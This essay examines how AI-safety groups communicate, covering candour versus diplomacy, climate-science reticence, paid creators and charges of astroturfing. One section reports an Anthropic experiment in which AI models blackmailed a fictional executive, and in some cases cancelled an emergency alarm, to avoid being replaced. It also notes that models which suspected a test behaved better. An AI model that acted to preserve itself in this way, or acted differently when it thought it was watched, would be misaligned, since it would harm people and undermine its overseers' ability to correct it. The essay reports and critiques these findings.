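In October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two of the founders of the AI company Conjecture, published a LessWrong post titled "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy." It criticized people who want AI progress to stop but ask for milder measures because they consider a stop infeasible. These people keep quiet about their full view so that officials will listen to the milder proposals. Leahy and Alfour called this lying even when every sentence is true, because the speaker can predict that listeners will end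 up believing something false. Most people reserve the word "lie" for false statements, but they can still agree that the practice is a serious problem.

They also thought that cautious people were helping to create the climate of opinion they used as an excuse. Suppose ten groups advise a ministry, and all ten would privately like to halt the most dangerous AI projects. Each asks only for better testing, because it expects officials to dismiss a halt as a fringe idea. Having heard ten expert groups and no mention of a halt, the officials reasonably conclude that only cranks want one. When an eleventh group asks for a halt, the officials dismiss it. The other ten feel vindicated, and they did judge the officials' view correctly, but that view was partly a result of their own silence.

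Nate Soares, MIRI's president, added in June 2025 that how people say something matters as well as what they say. He argued that listeners are good at noticing embarrassment, so someone who mentions extinction as if it were shameful to believe in invites them to treat it that way. He wanted people to raise it as a sensible concern that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share. He based this on his own experience of such conversations, which is weak evidence for a general rule. But if he is right, some of the bad reactions that taught people to be cautious were caused by how nervous they seemed.

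### MIRI's blunt strategy

By then MIRI had been trying the alternative for a year. In 2024 it made outreach a priority again, and its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, set out the plan. MIRI wants the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide, because it believes nothing less will prevent human extinction. It would like humanity to build smarter-than-human systems once people know how to do so safely, so it isn't seeking a permanent ban. As a less dramatic first step, it asks governments and AI companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing power and agreed procedures that would make a halt possible.

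MIRI's main audience is policymakers and their staff. Some of them can't assess the technical claims, so MIRI also wants to reach the people they ask for advice, especially those with a background in national security. It wants to reach the public because elected politicians try to please voters. It doesn't expect to convince a large majority of the people officials recognise as AI experts, and doesn't think it needs to.

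Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, stay within the Overton window (the range of policies that people can propose in public without being dismissed), and build up credibility rather than lose it by seeming weird. She thought they meant well but assumed MIRI didn't know how politics worked. MIRI had considered their approach and rejected it for three reasons. First, many other organisations were already taking it, and their staff often agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a watered-down version. Second, audiences had grown numb to ordinary political talk and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Third, the measures MIRI wanted were so drastic that only the full message would motivate anyone to adopt them.

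MIRI understandably doesn't name the people who agree with it in private, so outsiders can't tell how common such agreement is. People who make milder public statements may also simply hold milder beliefs. This possibility was central to the 2026 exchange in which Alexander criticised MIRI. Rob Bensinger, who had handled most of MIRI's communications for a decade, had accused effective altruists of spinning their statements about AI and playing down their fears to gain influence. Alexander replied that Karnofsky had publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had given a 25 percent chance that things would go really badly. He didn't think either man sounded like he was hiding his fears. A commenter who regularly talks to people who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy thought that Amodei sincerely considers an AI takeover unlikely, and that Bensinger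 had mistaken disagreement for tactics. The same commenter admitted that some effective altruists do equivocate. An anonymous survey of staff at several organisations, compared with what those organisations publish, would give a much better idea of how many do.

A group could test the claim about numb audiences, but MIRI offered no test. The argument from drastic measures depends on what one thinks governments need to do. If only a worldwide halt will work, a group that politely asks for safety testing gains nothing even if governments agree. A group that thinks testing and incident reporting would remove most of the danger has much less reason to be blunt, since it can get what it wants without persuading ministers that their children may die.

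Candour also shows listeners what a speaker believes, but it doesn't make the belief correct. A reader who replied to MIRI on LessWrong appreciated its straightforward language and responded just as directly. He put the chance of extinction this century below 20 percent, while several MIRI staff seemed to put it above 80 percent unless the world paused AI development. He thought MIRI relied on informal arguments and analogies and rarely made predictions about events before the catastrophe, which left outsiders no way to find out early whether it was wrong. He could make these criticisms only because MIRI had stated its position clearly.

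### Hiring people who argue validly

MIRI wanted its first communications staff to write extremely well, share its perspective and "restrict themselves to valid arguments". It found plenty of candidates with one or two of these qualities but very few with all three. Once the team was larger, MIRI hoped to hire good, honest writers and teach them its views on AI, since it thought this would be easier than teaching great writing to people who already agreed.

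The rule about valid arguments is the kind of fixed standard that Salamon recommends. It is demanding for people who are usually rewarded for whatever works, such as a frightening anecdote that proves nothing. The requirement to share MIRI's perspective is more worrying. If everyone who writes for MIRI already expects extinction, there may be nobody to notice when an argument seems valid only to people who accept its conclusion. The later plan to hire writers who don't yet agree would help, though the benefit may not last if their training persuades them.

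MIRI's other safeguard is to keep talking to very technical audiences, although most of what it writes for officials and the public is introductory. It describes these discussions as "putting ourselves on trial", and says that only technical people can hold it to a high standard. The discussions help because an expert will notice a gap that a legislator's aide would miss. But they need to include some experts who don't already agree with MIRI, and MIRI calls technical people its biggest advocates and the most deeply persuaded part of its audience. It has also said that it can manage without convincing most recognised experts.

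The communications team grew from two people to five in early 2024. All five agreed that the world should halt frontier AI, but Mitchell Howe writes in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that he was surprised by how much his colleagues disagreed about what audiences were like and what would persuade them. Senior staff knew the many ways clever people misunderstand MIRI's arguments. The new writers had taught difficult subjects to ordinary audiences, who tend to get lost in technical arguments. Each side doubted that the other's approach would work, and by spring Duleba had concluded that this was a major reason so little was getting published.

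They settled some of it in discussion and tried to settle the rest by experiment. One of the new writers tried out services for rapid message testing, while Duleba had long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI. The biggest difficulty was the writing itself. The team had to explain technical ideas with upsetting implications to people less technical than MIRI's usual readers, and it made many false starts in trying to be both approachable and precise. It missed its 2024 launch dates for a new website and struggled to find spokespeople, although it wanted someone other than Yudkowsky to become a public face of MIRI. Some staff were disappointed by how little they had published. Howe wrote that in 2025 they would err in the opposite direction and publish on time even if the wording didn't fully satisfy them.

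A group that softens its message has an easier job because it can leave out whatever readers find hard or upsetting. MIRI lost a good part of a year's output by keeping to its standards, which is a serious loss for an organisation that thinks the world has little time left.

### Is candour a kind of PR?

MIRI's communications work is public relations in the sense used here. MIRI has a press office, tests messages and plans which material should bring newcomers to its website. Duleba called these pretty standard tactics. She also wrote that MIRI communicates bluntly because it thinks bluntness has the best chance of success, and that MIRI comes across as exactly what it is. A consultant could recommend the same style to a client on the grounds that audiences like plain speakers.

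MIRI differs from such a client in what it would do if tests showed that a less blunt message worked better. Suppose MIRI tested two leaflets and found that officials responded better to the one that gave a 10 percent chance of extinction than to the one that gave its real estimate. A client who was blunt for effect would switch to 10 percent. MIRI has said that it is simply telling the truth as it knows it, and if it means this, it would keep its own number and perhaps reorder the paragraphs. Outsiders can't observe that choice directly, and they have some reason to wonder what MIRI would do, because one of its three reasons for bluntness is that nothing else will work, which somebody might one day disprove.

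In a related argument on LessWrong, people debated whether MIRI should give its own estimate at all. One commenter thought that near-certainty of doom sounded crazy and would damage the whole field's credibility. He suggested that MIRI say that some experts put the risk at 1 percent and others at 99, so humanity collectively has no idea. He thought this would alarm people enough. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that "we're really not sure" would be dishonest from people who are sure. Both had a point, and MIRI can say both that it expects extinction and that many experts don't, which tells listeners more than either statement alone. The employee said that drafts in progress did cite experts with lower estimates.

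### The deepfake campaign

Alfour returned to the subject in February 2026, after devising a plan for ControlAI to brief legislators directly about superintelligence and extinction. Policy experts had warned him that politicians couldn't listen to talk of extinction or binding regulation, and some had advised him to focus on current issues. He said they were wrong, citing the support ControlAI had since won from British legislators. He thought most politicians had never heard about the danger and needed little persuading once someone told them, because they also wanted to stay alive.

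Alfour blamed the long delay on what he called the Spectre, the AI safety community's tendency to keep finding clever alternatives to telling people about extinction. A technical person can study how AI models work, a policy person can join a think tank that rarely mentions extinction, and a donor can fund either. He conceded that each choice was intellectually defensible. But he thought they added up to a pattern of avoidance that felt like professionalism to the people involved and suited a community with many friends at AI companies. He considered it dishonest for someone who fears extinction and works in AI policy not to make that fear abundantly clear.

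Some readers who agreed with Alfour about honesty doubted his diagnosis. One thought his reports of what experts had said were too vague to judge. In this reader's view, the experts were wrong if they had told ControlAI to campaign on deepfakes, but if they had told it to seek more funding for government AI testing, nobody yet knew whose strategy was better. The reader added that Ben Lake, a Welsh MP who supports ControlAI, had spent much of a speech on experiments by Apollo, the kind of organisation Alfour had dismissed. Another reader looked for the Spectre in himself and found doubt. He found the arguments for catastrophe quite solid, but so many people considered them absurd that he wondered whether his own perspective was skewed. He also disliked the surveillance that a ban might require. If someone with these doubts speaks cautiously in public, his caution reflects his views fairly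 accurately.

Alfour says ControlAI once gave in to the Spectre too. To get started and attract funding, it ran short campaigns on the first international AI safety summit, the European Union's AI Act and deepfakes. It talked about extinction in them, but also about many other things. It then raised money for a sustained campaign on superintelligence, which began with traditional methods. Alfour found it hard to tell what those methods had achieved, and ControlAI turned to briefing legislators directly.

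Oliver Habryka thought the deepfake campaign was misleading because it used cherry-picked statistics and hardly any argument to make deepfakes look like a much bigger problem than they are. He also guessed that it was in bad faith, since he doubted that ControlAI really considered deepfakes a grave problem and suspected that it was mostly trying to slow AI down.

Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He quoted its webpage, which warned that anyone could fake a person's likeness from one photo or their voice from a ten-second clip, and that people used deepfakes for fraud and sexual abuse. He said these were arguments, written in plainer English than LessWrong readers are used to, and that a separate report contained the full case. He asked Habryka how serious he thought ControlAI believed deepfakes were, and which words on the page exaggerated that belief. He added that most people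 find fake pornography of real people abhorrent, regardless of any extinction risk.

That reply addresses the accuracy of the page better than the motive behind it. Even if every sentence about deepfakes was true and ControlAI's staff did care about the victims, a supporter who signed up to protect those victims might still feel misled on learning that the organisers' main purpose was to prevent superintelligence. If the organisers would not have run the same campaign had AI posed no threat to humanity's survival, then talking about deepfakes was another way of saying less than they thought. Alfour himself now recommends against such campaigns, but his essay would have been more persuasive if it had described this one as a mistake in honesty as well as in strategy.

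### What the pragmatists answer

People who prefer diplomatic language have a reasonable case. Coalitions need words that all their members can use, and the employees' statement of July 2026 attracted so many people partly because it avoided the most divisive language. A civil servant who wants to help may be able to put "loss of control" in a memo but not "everyone will die". If she has to choose, she will go back to an adviser who gives her language she can use rather than one who insists on the full message.

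Bluntness can also put off people who would have listened to somebody else. Alexander said readers often thanked him for making them take AI risk seriously after an encounter with MIRI had turned them away. He thought Amodei's writing about the danger sometimes seemed contradictory because Amodei was trying to raise the alarm while signalling that he wasn't one of "those MIRI people". The commenter who defended Open Philanthropy's former staff found this far-fetched, since most of Amodei's readers have never heard of MIRI and already find the danger implausible. Alexander supported MIRI's campaign for a pause as one of several desperate strategies that might work, but he resented MIRI attacking everyone who tried the others.

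This supports choosing words to suit the listener, and agreeing to a narrow text when others won't sign a broad one. It doesn't require anyone to conceal their other views. An organisation can sign a mild statement and publish its own estimate on its website, much as some of the employees gave theirs in individual comments. This may hurt the organisation if a reporter quotes the estimate to a nervous minister. But if a minister learns after three years of meetings that her adviser expected catastrophe all along, she may trust him less than if he had told her at the start.

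The pragmatists also need some idea of when they would say more. An adviser who is holding back his real view until the right moment would lose a little influence by speaking today, and the same will be true next month. Unless he decides beforehand what would count as the right moment, he can keep postponing for as long as he has influence to lose.

### Climate scientists and the least dramatic answer

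Climate scientists have debated the same question for longer, and with better data. James Hansen warned his colleagues that their reluctance to speak out could contribute to public inaction, while others replied that reticence protects them from crying wolf (Oreskes and Lewandowsky, *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, 2015). In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues compared past projections with what happened and concluded that scientists tended to err "on the side of least drama".

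Most of their evidence concerned the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that summarises climate research. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer ice had shrunk faster than the models predicted, and IPCC projections left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost might release. Temperatures rose about as much as the IPCC's later reports projected. Not all the errors were underestimates, since the IPCC's first report had projected too much warming and too much sea-level rise.

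Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists about two cases. In February 1992, NASA researchers who had measured high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical warned in a press release that a hole in the ozone layer could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was unexpectedly warm, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it wouldn't put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told the interviewers that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than the ones in the IPCC's report. This is direct testimony, though from only one scientist, that private and public views differed.

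The other case was the West Antarctic ice sheet. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, parts of it were changing much faster than the models could explain. The IPCC assumed that the ice would keep flowing into the sea at about the current rate, though it could have used the models with a warning, tried simpler methods of estimation, or presented its figures as a probable minimum. The report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, and its text explained that this left out any further speeding up of the ice flow. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres. Several IPCC authors defended the choice as the best possible judgement at the time, which it may have been, but an official who remembered only the range would have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case.

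Brysse and colleagues thought the main cause was scientists' own values. Scientists admire restraint and distrust emotion, so they demand more evidence for a frightening conclusion than for a dull one, and political attacks make them demand even more. Geologists had resisted the idea that a meteorite wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic, although no industry or political party cared about the answer. If this explanation is right, a research group can understate a danger even without a press officer or a nervous donor, so dismissing a press officer would not solve the problem.

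Other climate scientists weren't convinced. Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, called the evidence "weak tea". He thought the examples showed that scientists preferred what they could calculate, and he knew many researchers who readily made dramatic predictions, such as the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice. He had criticised those predictions because they lacked a physical basis, not because he feared drama. In the comments, a reader signing as "stefan" partly defended the theory. He considered the dramatic forecasters exceptions, since scientists who make bold claims risk ridicule and public attacks. He also suspected that reports written by consensus drift towards what most of their authors can accept.

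A longer record has since made the sea-level evidence less clear. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports that two of the university's researchers compared projections from the mid-1990s with three decades of satellite measurements and found the projections remarkably accurate. The IPCC's most likely figure was 8 centimetres and the sea rose by 9, according to heise online's *Climate change*. But the projections underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets, which could produce the worst outcomes, by 2 centimetres, so the rest of the estimate must have been about 1 centimetre too high.

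An AI safety group differs from the IPCC in ways that could reverse the bias. Its donors may reward alarm, and its five members don't need hundreds of colleagues to approve each sentence. It also can't check its estimate of extinction risk against the outcome thirty years later. It could, however, publish dated predictions of what AI systems will be able to do next year, which would answer the reader who complained that MIRI rarely made any. If the systems then turned out more dangerous than predicted, and the group's members had privately expected this, they would have to explain why they hadn't said so.

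## Short messages, paid creators and the competition for attention

Since 2025, AI safety groups have put a good deal of money into YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. People on YouTube scroll past dull titles, so someone who chooses titles by counting views will tend to pick the most alarming one the evidence can support, and may pick one that goes beyond the evidence. Climate scientists face a different pressure, because they risk losing their colleagues' respect when they sound dramatic.

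### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz makes videos about AI risk for Species, a YouTube channel with more than 300,000 subscribers. In 2025 he made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot used blackmail to prevent its own shutdown, and the video flopped. By his account in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, he had found a more dramatic detail buried in Anthropic's paper, so he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". The video then got 10 million views.

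*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes the experiment, which Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers told each of 16 AI models from several companies that it was handling email for a business. They had invented the business, its staff and all the emails. In the emails, the model read that an executive named Kyle planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. In some versions, it also read that colleagues had tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. Five leading models, each from a different company, blackmailed Kyle between 79 and 96 percent of the time. When nobody threatened to replace them, none of the models blackmailed anyone.

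The murder comes from a more extreme scenario. Kyle is trapped in a server room that is running out of oxygen, an automatic alarm calls for help, and the model can cancel the alarm. On average, the models cancelled it about 60 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94 percent of runs, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

Salib, a law professor, also calls this "murder", and the word would be fair for a person who cancelled a rescue to keep his job. But Spartz went further. Playing in the World Game's *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025) transcribes the opening, in which he says that a model "literally tried to murder a company employee". The employee, Kyle, was fictional, and nobody knows whether the models thought he was real. Salib thinks they may well have recognised the server-room scenario as a test, because it was so contrived. He doesn't find that comforting,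 since models that suspected a test behaved better than the others. A title such as "AI models let a man die in a simulation" would have been accurate and still fairly shocking, but Spartz hasn't reported trying one.

The blackmail finding was better evidence about how AI might behave in an office, so the new title directed viewers from the stronger result to the weaker one. The old title was also inaccurate, because the models had blackmailed an imaginary executive, not a researcher. It still appears in the name of Spartz's list of references, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*. The list also shows how the claim grew. Spartz cites Anthropic's appendix for most of his percentages, but for the sentence about literal murder he cites a Newsweek article about AI that "would kill humans to avoid shut down".

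Spartz told viewers 39 seconds into the video that this was an experiment. Just after the five-minute mark, he added that one model's blackmail rate fell from 96 percent to 37 percent when the researchers included instructions such as not to endanger human safety. A typical viewer would probably have stopped before then, since he has said that people watch roughly a third of a typical video of his, which here would be four and a half to five minutes. Far more people would have seen only the title. If one in twenty people clicked on it, 10 million views would mean that YouTube showed the title 200 million times, and that 190 million of those showings did not lead to a view.

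One before-and-after story can't prove that the title made the difference, because YouTube sometimes starts promoting an old video for other reasons. *Should other EA cause areas try to copy the recent success*, a forum post about a Species video that reached 8 million views in three weeks, attributed the success to talented presenters, punchy scripts and high production values. Those can't explain why the same video failed under one title and succeeded under another. Spartz seems to have responded to the numbers by moving from industry news to stories about how a superhuman AI might take over the world, because stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

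### A book title and a date

People have made similar complaints about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. "It" is superintelligence, and they limit the claim to systems built with anything like today's methods and understanding. Yudkowsky had set the same limit in a 2023 TIME article, quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, when he wrote that he expected everyone to die if somebody built a too-powerful AI "under present conditions".

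The title leaves out the condition and the "I expect". Leaving out the condition matters more, since someone who reads only the title would think MIRI wants a permanent ban. Leaving out "I expect" changes little, because the authors are close to certain. Unlike Spartz's title, this one gives strangers a fairly accurate idea of what the authors believe.

Others disagree about whether that belief is right. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, found it less coherent than their earlier writing. She pointed out that Yudkowsky was imagining hand-written programs in 2008, and that his conclusions had not changed even though engineers now train neural networks on huge amounts of human text. She thought this training might give AI some human values. Duncan Sabien, who now works for MIRI, replied that the argument had never depended on how AI is built. He said you can predict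 that a strong chess program will win without being able to predict its moves. He added that the book's online supplement had answered Collier's point about human text at length.

Another critic in that discussion thought Sabien's argument, that superintelligence would be very hard to make safe, was more modest than the claim on the book's cover. The critic found the argument reasonable, but he could imagine an unsafe AI that makes a deal with people, or one that has no goals of its own and so never acts against anyone. Sabien answered that he stood by the stronger claim too, and that MIRI spends much of its time showing why such scenarios fail. A short title makes it easier for its defenders to retreat to "very hard to make safe" when experts object, while the public goes on reading "everyone dies".

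The title of *AI 2027* raises a different problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, published it with several co-authors in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research and lose control of the result. 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for this, but people who know only the title tend to assume that the authors expected it to happen then. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI, the date by which he thought it as likely as not, was 2028 when the story came out, and at least one co-author's was several years later. By late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his to about 2030, and in April 2026 he and his colleagues moved their estimates earlier.

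The most likely year for an event can come well before the median year in a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5 percent chance of happening before 2027, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 12 percent in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48 percent thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, and she thinks there's a 75 percent chance that the event will happen after 2027. If she calls her story "2027" and the event doesn't happen that year, people will say she was wrong, even though she thought it would probably happen later.

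*AI 2027* needed dates because it is a story, and its authors had an honest reason for choosing theirs. But others retold the story, including AI in Context, a YouTube channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Its video of *AI 2027* got 6 million views, according to the channel's post about its next video, *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi* (2025). That video is about Grok, a chatbot from Musk's company that spent part of a day posting as "MechaHitler". Its title is also sensational, but it fairly describes what Grok's users saw.

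### Who pays for the videos

The groups started hiring creators because their own channels reached very few people. The videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTuber got 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. Video titles included "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes attention as the first stage of ControlAI's method, which includes buying advertisements for the public and sending cold emails to politicians.

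The Future of Life Institute pays creators directly. It had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. On its *Digital Media Accelerator* page, the institute asks for people who already have a following and want to discuss AI safety regularly. They can choose the format, from a TikTok account to a podcast series, but must tell their audience who paid. In September 2026 the institute began giving priority to applications about the companies' race to replace people, harms and incidents, and how humanity might lose control of AI.

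The Frame Fellowship, which Akshyae Singh founded with Austin Chen, trains creators. Singh reports in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* (2026) that it chose 11 people from more than 150 applicants for eight weeks in San Francisco, from January to March 2026. It covered the flights, housing, meals and production costs advertised in *The Frame Fellowship*, and paid a stipend. In return, fellows had to devote 60 percent of their content to AI's effects on society, including job losses as well as catastrophe. They made more than 260 pieces that received an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 each.

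The second group of 14 fellows started in September, and Frame has placed several inside organisations. *Meet the fellows* (2026) lists one who will turn the Center for AI Safety's research into content for the public and another who will build a "growth and content engine" for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Singh calls this the "Amplifier" track and offers host organisations fellows who will amplify their messages. These fellows are doing PR in the ordinary sense, though viewers may know them as independent creators.

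The Plz Don't Kill Us programme tried to be as different from that as possible. In July 2026 nearly 60 creators moved into Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley that the rationalist community uses for conferences. They lived there free for a month, and the organisers sent home anyone who didn't post a video of at least 15 seconds each day. MIRI paid part of the cost. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* explains that the videos could be about anything as long as they weren't cruel or negligently misinformed, and the organisers kept telling the creators they didn't have to mention AI.

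The application form ended with an obscene question about a cow. Several people who worry about extinction begged the organisers to remove it, but Ronny Fernandez, who ran the programme with the blogger Aella, wanted applicants to see that "we don't have a PR department or an HR department". Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you’d defile a cow* called the programme a "content farm". Refusing this PR advice did not make the organisers more candid about AI, because the question revealed nothing about their views on it. The question did help select applicants who shared the organisers' sense of humour.

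### Minutes per dollar

One organiser of the Berkeley programme, a MIRI employee who goes by keltan, hoped it would get more views per dollar than advertising. A year earlier, Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, had proposed a more elaborate measure. They multiply the minutes that people spend watching a channel by three scores and divide by its cost:

minutes × audience × fidelity × alignment ÷ dollars

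The audience score is higher if influential people watch. Fidelity measures how well viewers take in the intended message, and alignment measures how much the scorer likes that message. Good channels got 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Buying promotion on YouTube gets about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and paying people the world's average wage to watch would get 10. In a 2025 pitch for a creator fellowship, Mox, a San Francisco workspace, used a figure of 120 minutes per dollar and called it "attention arbitrage".

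None of the scores measures whether the message is true. Fidelity comes closest, but it compares what viewers understood with what the maker wanted them to understand. Even if raters lowered the fidelity score for exaggeration, a large enough audience would make up for the penalty. Suppose a video earns 1 million minutes with a fidelity of 0.5, and a more alarming title raises this to 10 million minutes while fidelity falls to 0.1. The score before costs doubles, from 500,000 to 1 million, which gives the maker the same incentive to exaggerate as the communications officer who earns a bonus for readership.

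The scores are also very uncertain. A creator scored at 18 adjusted minutes per dollar said the correct figure was 389, because Abramovitch and Chen had underestimated his audience and overestimated his costs. Abramovitch defended the cost estimate on the grounds that he had counted unpaid weeks of work for every creator. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argued that minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. Chen also had an interest in the results, as a founder of Frame.

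### Does editorial freedom help?

Fernandez worried that his programme might accidentally turn into an "indoctrination camp". He said that if fellows thought he or Aella was cool, they would have an incentive to agree with the two of them. He told Transformer's reporter that he would encourage anyone who wanted to argue against taking extinction risk seriously. The reporter watched hundreds of the programme's videos and never saw one that made that argument.

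That is informative even though most of the videos weren't about AI. Suppose she watched 300 videos, and 100 discussed AI. If 3 percent of those 100 had argued against the cause, she would have had about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Plenty of AI experts think the warnings are exaggerated, so a random group of 60 creators would surely have included a few dissenters. But nobody needed to tell these fellows what to say. Sceptics rarely apply to a programme called Plz Don't Kill Us, nearly every fellow the reporter interviewed had applied because of Aella, and Aella and Fernandez made almost all the admissions decisions. The fellows then spent a month with people who fear extinction, and some of their posters appeared at a protest against the AI race.

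The reporter isn't hostile to the cause. Transformer's publisher runs a fellowship that trains journalists to cover AI, and the reporter mentions it among earlier attempts to inform the public.

Giving creators freedom led to a video that a campaign manager might have cut. Avisha NessAiver, already an experienced science communicator, made a TikTok debunking exaggerated claims about how much water data centres use. Many of AI's critics like those claims. He followed it with another video that added nuance. The first got more than 6 million views, which shows that alarm isn't the only thing that attracts viewers.

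Funders can change what the public hears even if every creator is sincere and every sponsorship is labelled. For example, 90 creators might each make one video about AI a month, with 30 of them alarmed, 30 unsure and 30 convinced the danger is nonsense. If a funder then pays ten of the alarmed creators to make ten videos a month each, the number of alarmed videos rises from 30 to 120 a month, while the number of sceptical ones stays at 30. Viewers can learn from a label who paid for a video, but not how many sceptics the funder passed over.

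The prospect of more money also affects what creators say. After Frame's first eight weeks, 60 percent of the fellows received funding or contracts from the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and similar groups. A fellow who begins to doubt the argument during the program knows that these groups might hire her afterward, which may discourage her from voicing that doubt.

Hank Green is harder to influence in this way because he already has an audience and an income. After SciShow ran ControlAI's sponsored episode, he said that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and that he wanted viewers to hear a range of opinions. He had recently interviewed critics of AI hype on his own channel, without a sponsor, as well as a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A group that wants the creators it sponsors to feel free to say what they think would do well to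 choose people like him and fund a few sceptics. Given its September priorities, the Future of Life Institute is rather unlikely to fund sceptics.

### The case for the short version

In a 2026 discussion on the EA Forum, a commenter reported receiving nine emails about AI safety in one week. They averaged 2,699 words each and would take over an hour and a half to read at an ordinary speed. He wouldn't have changed a word of them, but he pointed out that most voters will give the subject a few minutes at best. He wanted somebody to write for those voters, with one shocking fact at a time and no caveats. In his view, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could have changed the debate if AI safety people hadn't immediately qualified it. He thought they should have joined in the alarm until a pause was inside the Overton window, and explained the complications later.

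The commenter's complaint about length is fair. But the people who quibbled with the book mostly did so because they disagreed with it. Keeping quiet would have meant concealing their own estimates to help someone else's slogan. The two-stage plan also assumes that the public will still be listening at the second stage. If a million people see the alarming version and one in twenty sees the correction, 950,000 are left with the exaggeration. The commenter offered Donald Trump's claim that Canada had been ripping off the United States as a model of effective communication, though he considered the claim a lie.

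Another participant in the discussion thought length and polish didn't matter. AI in Context turns viewers into newsletter subscribers, and Plz Don't Kill Us counted views, but neither asks the audience to do anything political. In this participant's view, using dozens of amateurs instead of one polished channel hadn't even varied the message, because they still arrived at "AI will kill us".

People can be brief without exaggerating. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who founded the research group Palisade, practised his message on strangers in bars and Ubers. He stopped using terms like "recursive self-improvement", which means AI that builds better AI, and told them, "I think we might all die." This is as alarming as the claims on YouTube, but it is what he believes, and he kept the "might". A useful test is whether a listener who later heard the full argument would feel misinformed.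 Ladish's listeners would not, but a viewer who clicked on "murder" and then learned about Kyle reasonably might.

The message with the largest audience so far had no sponsor. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he posted a warning that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". It drew more than 100 million views within days, many times the combined reach of Frame's first fellows. Fortune (2026) observed that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, and attributed the difference to reach and a more receptive political climate. The comparison with Frame's fellows favours Coxon, because a post can count as viewed when someone only scrolls past it. Still, his post suggests that a plain statement from someone who has just given up his job can compete with a professionally tested title.

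### The charge of manufactured support

Opponents call the creator programmes astroturfing, meaning a paid campaign presented as a spontaneous one. When Plz Don't Kill Us opened for applications, the investor Marc Andreessen described the core of "AI doomerism" as a Berkeley lifestyle grift funded by "unaccountable dark money". A couple of weeks earlier, his own firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had finished running an eight-week fellowship for content creators in San Francisco.

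The fellows weren't much bothered, though one of them, Camden, agreed that the programme fitted the technical definition of astroturfing. Another, Wyn, argued that artists have always needed someone's money and succeed only if the public likes them. That may be true of a band, but a voter who sees sixty people worry about extinction will naturally assume that they formed their opinions independently. The Future of Life Institute's disclosure rule addresses this problem for its own grants, as long as creators follow it. Transformer's account of the rules at Plz Don't Kill Us doesn't mention a disclosure rule.

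"Dark money" is a poor description of the movement's best-known donors, because newspapers regularly name the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose philanthropy is Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn. Both invested early in Anthropic, so critics also argue that the "doomers" want regulation that would favour that company. Kokotajlo replied that people in AI safety aren't raising the alarm to help AI laboratories. He thought many of them were too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them, which would make them too quiet about the risks.

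David Sacks, who has left the White House and started a political fund for AI, blames "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology, but the polls don't fit this very well. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction last among its worries about AI, behind lost jobs and damaged relationships. If doomers had created the public mood, people would probably worry more about extinction. Sacks could answer that many of the sponsored videos are about jobs, and those videos do count toward Frame's 60 percent rule. But most of the programmes began only in 2025 or later, and people had their own reasons to worry about work.

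The industry spends far more. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising over $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million. Even $75 million would pay for the Future of Life Institute's creator grants for more than sixty years. The sums aren't quite comparable, since the industry's funds are for elections, and donors worried about AI have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on research groups, think tanks and training. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, said money from both camps had polarised the subject and drawn attention away from what AI is already doing to civil rights.

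### Does alarm incite violence?

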